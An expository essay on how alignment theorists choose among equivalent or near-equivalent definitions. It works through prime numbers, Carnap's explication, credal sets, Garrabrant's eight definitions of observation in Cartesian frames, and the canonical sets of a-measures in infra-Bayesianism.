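# How theoretical alignment researchers choose among equivalent definitions

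## What it means for two definitions to be equivalent

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. A small number of researchers work on it mathematically, trying to define an agent's observations, beliefs and choices precisely enough to prove theorems about them. They often end up with several definitions of one idea that agree in all or nearly all cases, and have to pick one. Mathematicians have faced the same decision for much longer, with simpler concepts.

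Prime numbers can be defined in two equivalent ways. Under the school definition, the one most people learn, a whole number greater than 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it evenly. Algebraists also use the product definition, under which a number greater than 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product b × c, it divides b or c. (6 is not prime because it divides 4 × 9 = 36 but neither 4 nor 9.) Both definitions pick out the same whole numbers, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, but they lead mathematicians to different work. The school definition leads to questions about breaking things into pieces that can't be broken further, and counting those pieces. The product definition extends almost word for word from single numbers to certain collections of numbers, and algebraists call the collections that satisfy it prime ideals.

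Gibbons (2021), in *What is a prime, and who decides?*, informally surveyed undergraduate algebra textbooks and found no consensus on which of the two is the definition and which is a consequence. Among her examples, Robert Redfield uses the school definition for numbers and the product definition for polynomials, while Marlow Anderson and Todd Feil do the reverse.

### Four kinds of agreement

The word "equivalent" covers relations of very different strength. In the strongest, two definitions have the same extension, meaning they pick out exactly the same things, and a proof establishes this for every case. For primes, the proof has two parts. First, suppose that whenever p divides a product, it divides one of the factors, and let p = b × c. Then p divides b or c, say b, which forces b = p and c = 1, so the only divisors of p are 1 and p. Conversely, suppose the only divisors of p are 1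 and p, and that p divides b × c but not b. Then p and b share no divisor except 1, and Euclid's method of repeated division with remainder produces whole numbers x and y with px + by = 1. Multiplying by c gives pcx + bcy = c. Since p divides both terms on the left, it divides c.

That second half relies on division with remainder, which some number systems lack. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, gives the standard example, the numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. Here 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The number 2 still has only trivial divisors, so it meets the school definition. But it fails the product definition, because it divides the product of the two bracketed numbers without dividing either of them, since halving them leaves fractions. A claim that two definitions are equivalent should therefore state the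 domain over which the proof holds.

Two definitions or descriptions can also give the same answers to a fixed class of questions but different answers to others. Li (2025), in *Theoretical Equivalence as Representational Equivalence*, uses an example from physics. The same equation describes the motion of a cart pulled by a spring and slowed by friction, and the charge in a circuit with an inductor, a resistor and a capacitor. Inductance takes the place of mass, and resistance takes the place of friction. The two descriptions match on how the quantity changes over time but differ on what the quantity is. A claim that such a pair is equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of questions.

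Two numerical measures are equivalent in a looser sense if they never differ by more than some fixed amount c, however large the things they measure. For example, the number of digits in a positive whole number n and its base-10 logarithm never differ by more than 1. That difference is negligible for a number with a million digits, but it matters for small numbers. 2 and 9 have the same number of digits but different logarithms. In general, if one measure puts x below y by more than 2c, the other must agree on the order, but closer comparisons can come out either way. A constant difference can also matter when the measure is used as an exponent, since adding 10 to a measure m multiplies 2ᵐ by 1,024.

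Sometimes two definitions have merely agreed on every example anyone has tried, and someone may later prove them equivalent or find a counterexample. Tappenden recalls that Carl Friedrich Gauss and Ernst Kummer, working in enlarged number systems, took "the integers" to be whatever they could build from ordinary whole numbers and the one new number they had added. This worked in the systems they studied, but it doesn't work in general. If the new number is √5, for instance, their recipe misses (1 + √5)/2, which behaves like an integer in the ways that matter, since it solves x² = x + 1. In 1871, Richard Dedekind gave the definition that mathematicians still use.

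Two definitions are near-equivalent if they agree up to a constant, or on most but not all cases of interest. The choice between near-equivalent definitions clearly has consequences. It is less obvious why the choice should matter when two definitions have been proved equivalent.

### Why the choice outlasts the proof

One reason is that researchers rarely stay in the domain where they proved the equivalence. When number theorists moved to systems like the one containing √−5, where the two properties of primes are no longer equivalent, they had to decide which property would keep the name "prime". They made the product definition canonical, meaning the official one about which they state their theorems, and renamed the school property "irreducible". According to Tappenden, they chose the product definition because the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on it.

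Another reason is labour. For two odd primes p and q, one can ask whether some square leaves the same remainder as p on division by q, and then ask the same with p and q exchanged. The law of quadratic reciprocity links the answers: they match, unless p and q both leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case they are opposite. Number theorists define a symbol (p/q), the Legendre symbol, which equals 1 if such a square exists and −1 if it does not. For distinct odd primes the law then fits on one line:

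(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

Gauss's first proof of quadratic reciprocity had eight cases, which Dirichlet reduced to two by slightly generalising the Legendre symbol. One could fairly suspect a trick, because the cases have moved from the theorem into the definition. Tappenden answers that the symbol later turned out to be a special case of the much more general Artin symbol. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since mathematicians were looking for a theory that would contain quadratic reciprocity, and Tappenden grants that anyone can contrive a generalisation of anything. He relies more on how many apparently separate fields the general theory connected.

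Equivalent formulations can also lead people to try different things next. The physicist Richard Feynman made this point in his 1965 Nobel lecture. Paul Dirac had pictured the positron as a hole in a sea of negative-energy electrons, while Feynman treated it as an electron travelling backwards in time. Feynman regarded the two pictures as exactly equivalent, but he argued that theories with identical predictions are "not psychologically identical" to someone trying to extend them, because each picture prompts different modifications. He acknowledged that most of the ideas he had developed along the way played no part in the final theory. He therefore concluded that physicists should collectively know many formulations, since nobody can tell beforehand which one will help.

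### Criteria for choosing

The reasons that alignment researchers give for their choices fall roughly under four heads.

- **Elegance:** the definition is short, free of arbitrary choices and productive of simple proofs.
- **Presentability:** it is easy to explain to its intended audience.
- **Interpretability:** its parts have a clear meaning. (Elsewhere in AI research the word refers to the study of what goes on inside neural networks; here it never does.)
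- **Fit to intended behaviour:** it gives the answers its authors wanted in the cases they care about.

The four names are labels for sorting the reasons, and the researchers' own words appear with each case.

Two definitions with the same extension give the same answers and fit equally well, so fit can separate them only after someone enlarges the domain. But if two definitions are only nearly equivalent, fit alone can decide between them. People can also reach the same verdict using different criteria. Gibbons excludes 1 from the primes on grounds of fit. Including it would break the theorem that every number factors into primes in only one way, since 6 could be written as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 or 1 × 1 × 2 × 3. A number theorist who corresponded with Tappenden found this argument "not particularly compelling", and excluded 1 because modern algebra treats numbers that divide 1 as a different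 kind of thing from primes, which is closer to an argument from interpretability.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up an older list of criteria for a related task he called explication, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that can serve the same purpose. De Benedetto (2023) quotes his advice to first make the vague concept as clear as possible with examples and informal explanation, even though it cannot be exact. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, sets out his four criteria for the replacement. It should be similar to the old concept in its intended uses, exact, fruitful (useful in stating laws and in linking up with established theories), and simple, though simplicity counts only after the rest. All four are matters of degree, and some similarity can be given up. For example, biologists stopped classing whales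 as fish because the narrower concept of fish was more useful to them.

Carnap's list only partly matches the other list. His similarity is close to fit, and elegance covers his simplicity and part of his fruitfulness. His exactness hardly ever decides between rival formal definitions, because all of them are exact. Nothing on his list corresponds to presentability, perhaps because he was asking what makes a concept good for science rather than what makes a paper readable.

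Carnap's own work shows how easily two near-equivalent definitions can be mistaken for one. He gave two exact readings of the claim that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis: the evidence leaves the hypothesis with a probability above some threshold, or the evidence raises its probability. The readings often agree. But if the threshold is 50 per cent, evidence that raises a hypothesis from 1 per cent to 20 per cent confirms it only in the second sense, and evidence that lowers one from 95 per cent to 90 per cent confirms it only in the first. Carnap later admitted that parts of his book's first edition had conflated the two. Separating them also solved a puzzle of Carl Hempel's, in which plausible-looking principles of confirmation implied that every hypothesis confirms every other, because some of the principles were about one reading and some about the other.

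Carnap held that no explication is the correct one, just as no language is, and that an explication can only serve a purpose better or worse. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear when that vagueness is removed. Tappenden makes a stronger claim. He compares the new definition of "prime" to the change relativity made to the definition of kinetic energy, and calls such a change an advance in knowledge. That description would also fit the acceptance of Alan Turing's account of computability. Gibbons considers the same two definitions of "prime" and concludes that mathematicians are making it up as they go along. The choices made in alignment theory raise the same question of whether a choice of definition can be right or only convenient.

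### Probability, expected utility and credal sets

Many of the definitions in alignment theory concern belief and choice, and they start from a standard model. A probability distribution assigns each possible state of the world a number from 0 to 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. The probability of an event is the sum over the states in which it happens. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities weighted by probability,

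E(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state),

and the standard theory tells an agent to choose the act for which this is highest. Doubling every utility, or adding 5 to each, changes the expected utilities and never changes which act comes out on top. The old and new utility functions are thus equivalent for questions about choice.

An experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 casts doubt on the model's requirement that everything have an exact probability. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 1 if it wins.

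| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | green | from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or blue | from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | green or blue | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also IV to III. The first preference alone is easy to justify, since someone might expect few green balls. But an agent who maximises expected utility with a single distribution cannot have both preferences. If r, g and b are the probabilities of the colours, preferring I to II requires r > g, while preferring IV to III requires g + b > r + b, and so g > r.

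Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, present the usual solution, representing belief by a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions, without privileging any member. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" that it contains its own boundary. For the urn, the set consists of all distributions with r = 1/3, g anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and b = 2/3 − g. This kind of uncertainty, to which the agent assigns no probability, is called Knightian uncertainty. Choosing between bets also requires a decision rule, and one simple rule ranks each bet by its lowest expected value across the set. Those values are 1/3 for I and 0 for II, and 2/3 for IV and 1/3 for III, so the rule favors I over II and IV over III, as people do.

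The pattern has other explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the odds, a suspicion that ordinary probabilities can model. The entry also cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than its fame suggests.

A credal set can be defined in more than one way. For any bet on the urn, the expected value changes linearly as g runs from 0 to 2/3, so its lowest and highest values occur at the ends. The two end distributions therefore give the same bounds as the whole set. Liell-Cock and Staton identify a credal set with its corner points, because mixing those points recovers the rest of the set. Without the mixing, the pair is equivalent to the full set only for questions about bounds. For example, the full set allows green to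 have a probability of exactly 1/3, but the pair does not. Describing the set only by separate ranges for green and blue also loses the fact that the two probabilities always add up to 2/3.

### Where the work appears

Few people do this research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts all technical AI safety work at 620 full-time equivalents in 2025. It lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), with ten full-time equivalents and a closure year of 2024.

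Much of the work appears first as posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website that opened under that name in October 2018. It replaced an Agent Foundations Forum dating from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*. The entry quotes the founders as saying that two decades earlier they might have built up a journal or a conference, and that they expected a forum to offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. *An Alignment Journal*, written by people planning a new journal for the field, calls the field's peer review "particularly fragmented" and argues that forums are faster but do less to certify quality.

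Review on the forum happens mostly in comments, which can catch real errors. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2020) studied what an agent can control, meaning what it can both bring about and prevent. He claimed that an agent who can choose which of two games to play controls only what it could already control in one game or the other. Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments. In one game the agent can force outcome x but not y, and in the other it can force y but not x. It controls the outcome in neither game, yet an agent free to pick the game can force either result. Garrabrant deleted the claim and replied, "This is the danger of 'Trivial' proofs." Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) later presented the theory to which the post belonged in a more conventional form in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper on decision theory and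 formal epistemology.

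## Cartesian frames: eight definitions of what an agent can observe

Most mathematical models of an agent start with a list of its inputs and outputs. Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, where Ramana Kumar found the false "trivial" claim, starts with only a set of options and what each option leads to, so Garrabrant had to define "input". He wrote eight definitions, set out to prove them equivalent, and kept them all because they suggest different ways to think about observation.

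### An agent as a matrix

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts: a set A of ways the agent can be, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function that assigns a world, written a · e, to each pair of a in A and e in E. If both sets are finite, the frame is a matrix whose rows are the members of A, whose columns are the members of E, and whose entries are worlds. The same worlds can be divided into agent and environment in several ways. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the theory, Rohin Shah gives the example of a sports team, where one can treat the whole team as the agent, or one player as the agent and the other players as part of the environment.

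In a 2020 talk, Garrabrant illustrated the theory with an agent that may or may not carry an umbrella. The four possible worlds are ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). An agent that chooses without knowing the weather has two rows, one for each choice.

| Uninformed agent | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

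An agent that knows the weather has four, because it can also make the umbrella depend on the weather.

| Informed agent | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if rain | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if sun | nr | us |

Nothing in the second matrix stands for a window or a weather forecast. The agent counts as knowing the weather only because it has the two extra rows, and Garrabrant's original definition of observing generalises this. Let S be an event, meaning a set of worlds. The agent can observe S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, it also has a row a that copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. That is, for every column e,

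a · e = a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and a · e = a₁ · e otherwise.

Rain is the event {ur, nr}. Let a₀ be "umbrella" and a₁ be "no umbrella". The required row has ur under rain and ns under sun. The uninformed agent has no such row, so it can't observe rain. The informed agent can, because it has a row for each of the four ways to combine a rain entry with a sun entry.

Neither agent can observe whether it is carrying an umbrella, because the definition would require a row meaning "no umbrella if I have one, umbrella if I don't". No such row can exist, since if its entry under rain were ur, it would have to be nr, and if it were nr, it would have to be ur. The same argument shows that if an event S is observable, the entries in each column must be either all inside S or all outside it. An agent with at least one possible environment therefore never observes an event it controls.

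The definition has some odd consequences. An agent with a single row observes everything, since a₀ and a₁ are always that same row, which matches both. Garrabrant also adds a column to the informed agent's matrix in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then "observes" whether the meteor strikes, because all its rows have the same entry in that column. He defends such results by saying that the framework is only about what an agent can condition its choices on. The definition therefore fits poorly with the idea of observing as acquiring information, and the other seven definitions fit no better, since they are equivalent to it.

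### The eight definitions

The other definitions compare whole frames, so they need a standard for when two frames count as the same. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that two rows with identical entries are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. They therefore merge identical rows and identical columns, and call two frames biextensionally equivalent if the resulting matrices match apart from labels. The merged matrix is a canonical form that represents all the frames that differ only in duplicates. They also define the same relation through maps between frames, but use that definition only in the appendices, where it makes the proofs easier.

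*Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a reference list for the theory, gives all eight definitions of observability as formulas. Each definition applies to a finite partition of W, such as {rain, sun}, which sorts the worlds into non-overlapping cells. In the table, "is" means "is biextensionally equivalent to".

| Family | The agent can observe the partition if |
|---|---|
| Subsets | it can observe each cell, by the rule above |
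| Conditional policies | for every way of assigning a row to each cell, it has one row that copies the assigned row within each cell |
| Additive | its frame is a product of frames, one per cell, each containing only worlds from that cell |
| Additive, constructive | the same, where each factor is the original frame without the columns that are not wholly inside the cell |
| Multiplicative | its frame is a tensor of frames, one per cell, each with an agent that is powerless outside that cell |
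| Multiplicative, constructive | the same, with a recipe for building each factor from the original frame |
| Internalising-externalising | its frame is what results when some agent takes control of the partition and then hands it back to the environment |
| Internalising-externalising, constructive | its own frame survives that round trip |

Some of the eight definitions are variants of others. In each of the last three families, one definition requires that suitable pieces exist and the other specifies them. The conditional policies definition applies the subset rule to all cells at once. In the umbrella example, there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to assign one of the informed agent's rows to rain and one to sun, and the same four rows cover all sixteen.

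**The additive reading.** In the product of two frames, the environment chooses which of two games to play, and the agent must have an option ready for each. Each row of the product is a pair of rows, one from each frame, and its columns are the columns of both. Take a rain frame with the single column (ur, nr) and a sun frame with the single column (us, ns). Their product is the informed agent's matrix, with four rows and two columns. The uninformed agent's matrix can't be such a product, because a rain frame containing ur and a sun frame containing ns always produce a row with both. Garrabrant reads this as splitting the observer into two agents, one that chooses for rainy worlds and is promised rain, and another that chooses for sunny worlds and is promised sun.

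**The multiplicative reading**

An agent is powerless outside S if every column with an entry outside S has the same entry in every row. The constructive recipe gives the following frame for the part of the agent that decides what to do when it rains.

| Rain member | rain | sun, with umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us | ns |
| no umbrella | nr | us | ns |

The sun member is the same with rain and sun swapped. The tensor of two frames (A, E, ·) and (B, F, ⋆) describes their agents as a team. Its rows are again pairs, but each column is now a consistent way for the environment to respond to both members. A column is a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, with a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a and b, so that both members end up in the same world. Only two such pairs of functions exist here. In one, the rain member faces rain whatever the sun member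 picks, and the sun member faces whichever fixed rainy world the rain member has produced. The other reverses the roles. The tensor therefore has four rows and two columns, and it too is the informed agent's matrix.

On this reading, the rain member can assume that its choice makes no difference if it doesn't rain, but it can't assume that it will rain. Garrabrant calls the additive picture updateful and the multiplicative one updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before it observed anything. He prefers the multiplicative definition, although it is more complicated, because it extends more naturally to approximate observation. If the agent occasionally misreads the weather, the rain member has a small influence on sunny worlds, and "powerless" relaxes to "almost powerless". The additive definition removes the sunny worlds from the rain agent's frame, so it has no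 obvious place for that influence. This argument from fit applies only outside the domain where the definitions are equivalent. It is also informal, since Garrabrant doesn't define approximate observation in a way that would let anyone check it.

**The internalising-externalising reading.** Internalising the weather means letting the agent choose it. The uninformed agent then has four rows (ur, us, nr, ns) and a single column. Externalising the weather again sorts those rows into a rainy pair and a sunny pair. The environment chooses the pair, and the agent fixes in advance which row it would play from each. It can do so in four ways, which gives the informed agent's matrix. The two steps leave the informed agent unchanged but give the uninformed agent the two rows it lacked, so only the informed agent meets the definition. For Garrabrant, observing the weather means exactly being able to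 entangle one's other choices with it.

When a reader asked him for a philosophical interpretation of this pair, he had little to add, but he suggested that a weaker condition might match intuition better. Under that condition, an agent can observe S if the agent that remains after externalising S can observe S. In the umbrella example, externalising the decision to carry an umbrella leaves the uninformed agent with one row, so under the weaker condition this agent does observe whether it has an umbrella, though it still can't observe rain.

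Externalising also lets the theory describe learning over time. As Shah points out, a chess player can't strictly observe her opponent's first reply, since her own opening move can't depend on it. Externalising her opening move leaves an agent that makes the rest of her decisions, and that agent can observe the reply.

### Why the subset and additive definitions agree

Garrabrant proves this equivalence for a single event S and its complement. Suppose first that the frame is a product of one frame with worlds only in S and another with worlds only outside it. Each row is then a pair. Given two rows (a₀, b₀) and (a₁, b₁), the row (a₀, b₁) matches the first inside S and the second outside it, as the subset definition requires.

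For the converse, suppose the agent can observe S in the original sense and has at least one row. Every column then lies entirely inside or entirely outside S, as the umbrella paradox showed. Split the matrix into those two blocks of columns and take their product. A row of the product is a pair (a₀, a₁), with the entries of a₀ in the first block and those of a₁ in the second. Because S is observable, the original matrix also has a row with these entries. Every original row a appears in the product as (a, a). The two matrices therefore have the same columns and the same distinct rows, so they are biextensionally equivalent.

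They need not be the same size. Splitting the informed agent's matrix this way and recombining it gives sixteen rows, only four of them distinct. Without the rule about duplicates, the constructive additive definition would wrongly imply that this agent can't observe rain.

### The agent with no options

The proof above leaves out agents with no rows, and a reader commenting on the eight definitions found that this omission matters. The null frame has no rows and no columns. Its agent observes everything under the subset definition, since there are no pairs of rows to check, and under the constructive additive definition, since a product of null frames is null. But the tensor of two null frames has one column, because a column of a tensor is a pair of functions and there is exactly one function from the empty set to itself. A frame with one column isn't equivalent to a frame with none, so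 under the constructive multiplicative definition the null agent can't observe any partition with two or more cells.

The repair was to add a clause that makes every partition observable when A is empty. The internalising-externalising definitions already had this clause, and the reader confirmed that the equivalence holds once the multiplicative definitions have it too. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* omits the clause from the multiplicative definitions, so its constructive multiplicative definition still gives a different result for the null frame than the other seven do.

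Nobody is likely to build an agent with no options, but the case shows that more definitions take more work to check. Readers found that the conditional policies definition failed when W was empty, so Garrabrant required W to contain at least one world. They also found that a step in the multiplicative proof failed for frames with duplicate columns, and they fixed it by merging the duplicates first. None of these errors affected the original definition.

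### Three definitions of a subagent

The theory also gives three equivalent definitions of a subagent. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob form a team, and a button ends up pressed if either of them presses it. The team's frame has two rows, "pressed" and "unpressed", and one column. Alice's frame has two rows for her own choice and two columns for Bob's. All three definitions should count Alice as a subagent of the team.

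Two of the eight definitions use morphisms. A morphism from a frame C = (A, E, ·) to a frame D = (B, F, ⋆) is an interface that lets C's agent play D's game. It has a function g that maps rows of C to rows of D and a function h that maps columns of D to columns of C, with a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

- **Categorical:** let ⊥ be the frame with one column and a row for every world, so that its agent simply picks the world. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be split into a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.
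- **Currying:** C is a subagent of D if there is a frame Z whose "worlds" are the rows of D, such that feeding Z's results into D gives C, up to biextensional equivalence.
- **Covering:** C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, some morphism from C to D translates some column of D into e.

The currying definition is the easiest to picture. Z is the matrix in which Alice and Bob together determine which row the team plays. Under the covering definition, the column "Bob presses" comes from the morphism that translates both of Alice's options into "pressed", and the column "Bob doesn't press" comes from the one that translates her options literally. The categorical definition is the covering definition in another form, because the morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond one-to-one to the columns of C.

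Garrabrant and colleagues prove the equivalence by showing that the covering and categorical definitions imply each other, that covering implies currying, and that currying implies categorical. They then use whichever definition makes the next proof short. The categorical definition lets them show with a single diagram that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. They use the currying definition to prove that every subagent can be reached in two steps: the larger agent commits to some of its options, and the resulting agent then hands part of its choice to the environment.

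### What the paper for philosophers kept

Their paper, which they describe as a fragment of the framework, contains none of the eight definitions of observability. It defines simpler operations related to products, such as assuming, externalising and internalising, but never uses them to define what an agent observes. They give no specific reason for the omission. They say they aimed to introduce core parts of the theory to philosophers, and they single out subagency as the most intriguing part.

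There they put the categorical and currying definitions in the main text and moved the covering definition to an appendix, where they introduce it "for ease of use in proofs". They present frames mainly as matrices because these are "more familiar to the working decision theorist", though they hope to rewrite the theory in purely categorical terms later. The first reason concerns elegance, in the sense of simple proofs, and the second concerns presentability, so neither implies that one definition describes subagents more accurately than another.

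### Is it worth keeping eight?

Shah's summary is some evidence that giving several equivalent definitions helps a reader. He found the equivalent definitions of observability the most interesting part of the theory. He also learned from the theory that the environment must have all the control over whatever an agent observes, though this is his own phrasing and he wasn't sure Garrabrant would accept it. He skipped most of the proofs but could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. But he covered only four definitions of observability, all in words, and left out the general definition of a subagent because he found it too unintuitive.

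The agreement of the eight definitions supports the concept less than it may seem to, because Garrabrant built them all himself, inside one framework, and looked for ones that would match the first. Agreement is stronger evidence when people working separately arrive at the same notion, since that suggests the notion doesn't depend on their starting points.

The better reason to keep several definitions is Feynman's point about physics that equivalent theories suggest different modifications. Garrabrant has one modification in mind, approximate observation, and expects the multiplicative definition to still work for it. That justifies keeping this definition alongside the subset rule, which takes one line to state and requires no operations on frames. There is also a case for keeping the internalising-externalising pair, because it is linked to learning over time. The constructive variants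 are mostly useful for writing proofs, and a reader who wants to know what "observe" means in the theory can skip them.

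## Infra-Bayesianism: one representative for all sets of beliefs that behave alike

Garrabrant merged duplicate rows and columns so that one matrix could represent every frame that differed from it only in duplicates. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel faced a harder version of this problem in their theory, infra-Bayesianism. An agent's hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions with some extra numbers attached, and very different sets can lead to exactly the same choices. Kosoy and Appel found a standard representative for each group of sets that lead to the same choices, and proved that it works. They later changed it more than once.

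### Learning in a world too complex to describe

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a full probability distribution over what will happen, and shifts weight towards the ones that predict well. The usual guarantees for such learners assume that one hypothesis on the list is true. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor (Appel's username) and Vanessa argue that this assumption fails for any realistic agent. The world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other, more complex agents, so no hypothesis simple enough for the agent to compute can describe the world exactly.

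Their remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis that every second bit is 0. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give the pattern probability 1, whatever they imply about the other bits. Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the other bits, and that an agent can only work with distributions it can compute. A Bayesian agent is therefore wrongly certain that the world is computationally simple.

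An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over sets of probability distributions. Within each set, it judges policies by the worst-case rule from the Ellsberg urn, as if an adversary, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, had picked the distribution. If the hypotheses are learnable and the true distribution is in one of the sets, the agent eventually gets at least the utility that this set guarantees.

### What a set of distributions leaves out

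Credal sets are enough for an agent that makes a complete plan and sticks to it, but they cause trouble when the agent updates partway through. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns no probability to either.

| Environment | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
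|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails loses no utility in either environment, so the agent only has to choose what to say on heads. Before the flip, planning to say "tails" on heads has an expected utility of 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse heads, so its worst case is 0.5. Planning to say "heads" has 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. The best plan is therefore to say "tails" whatever happens. But if the coin lands heads and the agent updates both distributions in the ordinary way, each answer gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both worst cases are then 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

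To fix this, the agent has to remember two more things. It leaves the probability of heads at 0.5 instead of scaling it up to 1, and it adds the expected utility it had secured in the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse heads. "Heads" is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse heads, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. These values match those in the original plan, so the agent keeps to it.

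An a-measure is a pair (m, b) that holds this information. The measure m gives each outcome a non-negative mass, and the total need not be 1. The number b is the non-negative utility that the agent gets whatever happens next. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with total mass 1 and b = 0.

### Building the canonical form

Before defining anything, Diffractor and Vanessa set three requirements for the theory. The second was that a hypothesis should "collapse 'secretly equivalent' sets", so that any two distinct hypotheses behave differently in some relevant way. To meet it, they had to define what counts as a meaningful difference, find a canonical form for each group of sets that behave alike, and prove that this form accounts for every case of equivalence.

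They define behaviour through worst-case values. Let f be a function that gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. (If there are infinitely many outcomes, f must also be continuous.) Write m(f) for the sum, over all outcomes, of mass times utility. A set B then gives f the value

E_B(f) = inf of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in B,

where "inf", the infimum, is the minimum if there is one and otherwise the limit that the values approach from above. Two sets behave alike if they give the same value to every such f.

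This example has two outcomes, x and y, and a set with two members, P and Q. P gives x probability 0.3, and Q gives it 0.7. The table shows the values that P, Q and two other points assign to three choices of f.

| Point | Mass at x | Mass at y | b | f = 1 at x, 0 at y | f = 0 at x, 1 at y | f = 1 at x, 0.5 at y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
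| Half P, half Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The first two steps add every mixture of P and Q and any missing boundary points, which produces a credal set. As with Ellsberg's urn, these additions don't change any worst case, because a mixture's value lies between the values of the points it mixes.

The third step, upper completion, adds every point whose value, for every f, is at least as high as that of some point already in the set. Murphy never needs to choose these new points, so adding them doesn't change the worst-case value. Kosoy and Appel generate them by adding sa-measures to points already in the set. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may be negative in places, provided that b is at least as large as the total negative mass. For example, m could be −0.5 at x and 0 at y, with b = 0.5. The value of this sa-measure is 0.5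 − 0.5 × f(x), which can't be negative because f(x) is at most 1. Adding it to Q gives R, so R's value is never lower than Q's.

R is an a-measure, with no negative mass anywhere. But P, Q and their mixtures all have at least 0.3 at x, and R has only 0.2. Adding an a-measure can't reduce the mass at x, so it can't turn any of them into R. Upper completion with a-measures alone would therefore leave R out, and two sets that differed only in R would count as different beliefs despite behaving identically.

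The finished set is the largest one with the original behaviour, but it is unwieldy because it extends to infinity and contains points with negative mass. In practice one can work with its minimal points, those that one can't obtain by adding a nonzero sa-measure to another point of the set. In the example, these are P, Q and the mixtures between them. The minimal points alone determine every worst-case value, and completing them gives back the whole set.

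### Why no two completed sets behave alike

Kosoy and Appel then prove that if two non-empty sets are closed, convex and upper complete, and they are not the same set, some f with values between 0 and 1 has a different worst-case value in each. The argument is short for two outcomes. Suppose a point M belongs to the first set but not to the second. Because the second set is closed and convex, some linear function

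αm(x) + βm(y) + γb

gives M a lower value than it gives anything in the second set. This function can't be negative on any sa-measure. If it were, one could add larger and larger multiples of that sa-measure to a point of the second set, without ever leaving the set, and the values would fall below M's.

Applying the function to the sa-measure with mass 1 at x and b = 0 shows that α is at least 0. Applying it to the one with mass −1 at x and b = 1 shows that α is at most γ. The same bounds hold for β. Dividing the function by γ therefore gives m(f) + b, where the two utilities of f, α/γ and β/γ, both lie between 0 and 1. This f is one of the permitted questions, and its answer differs between the two sets.

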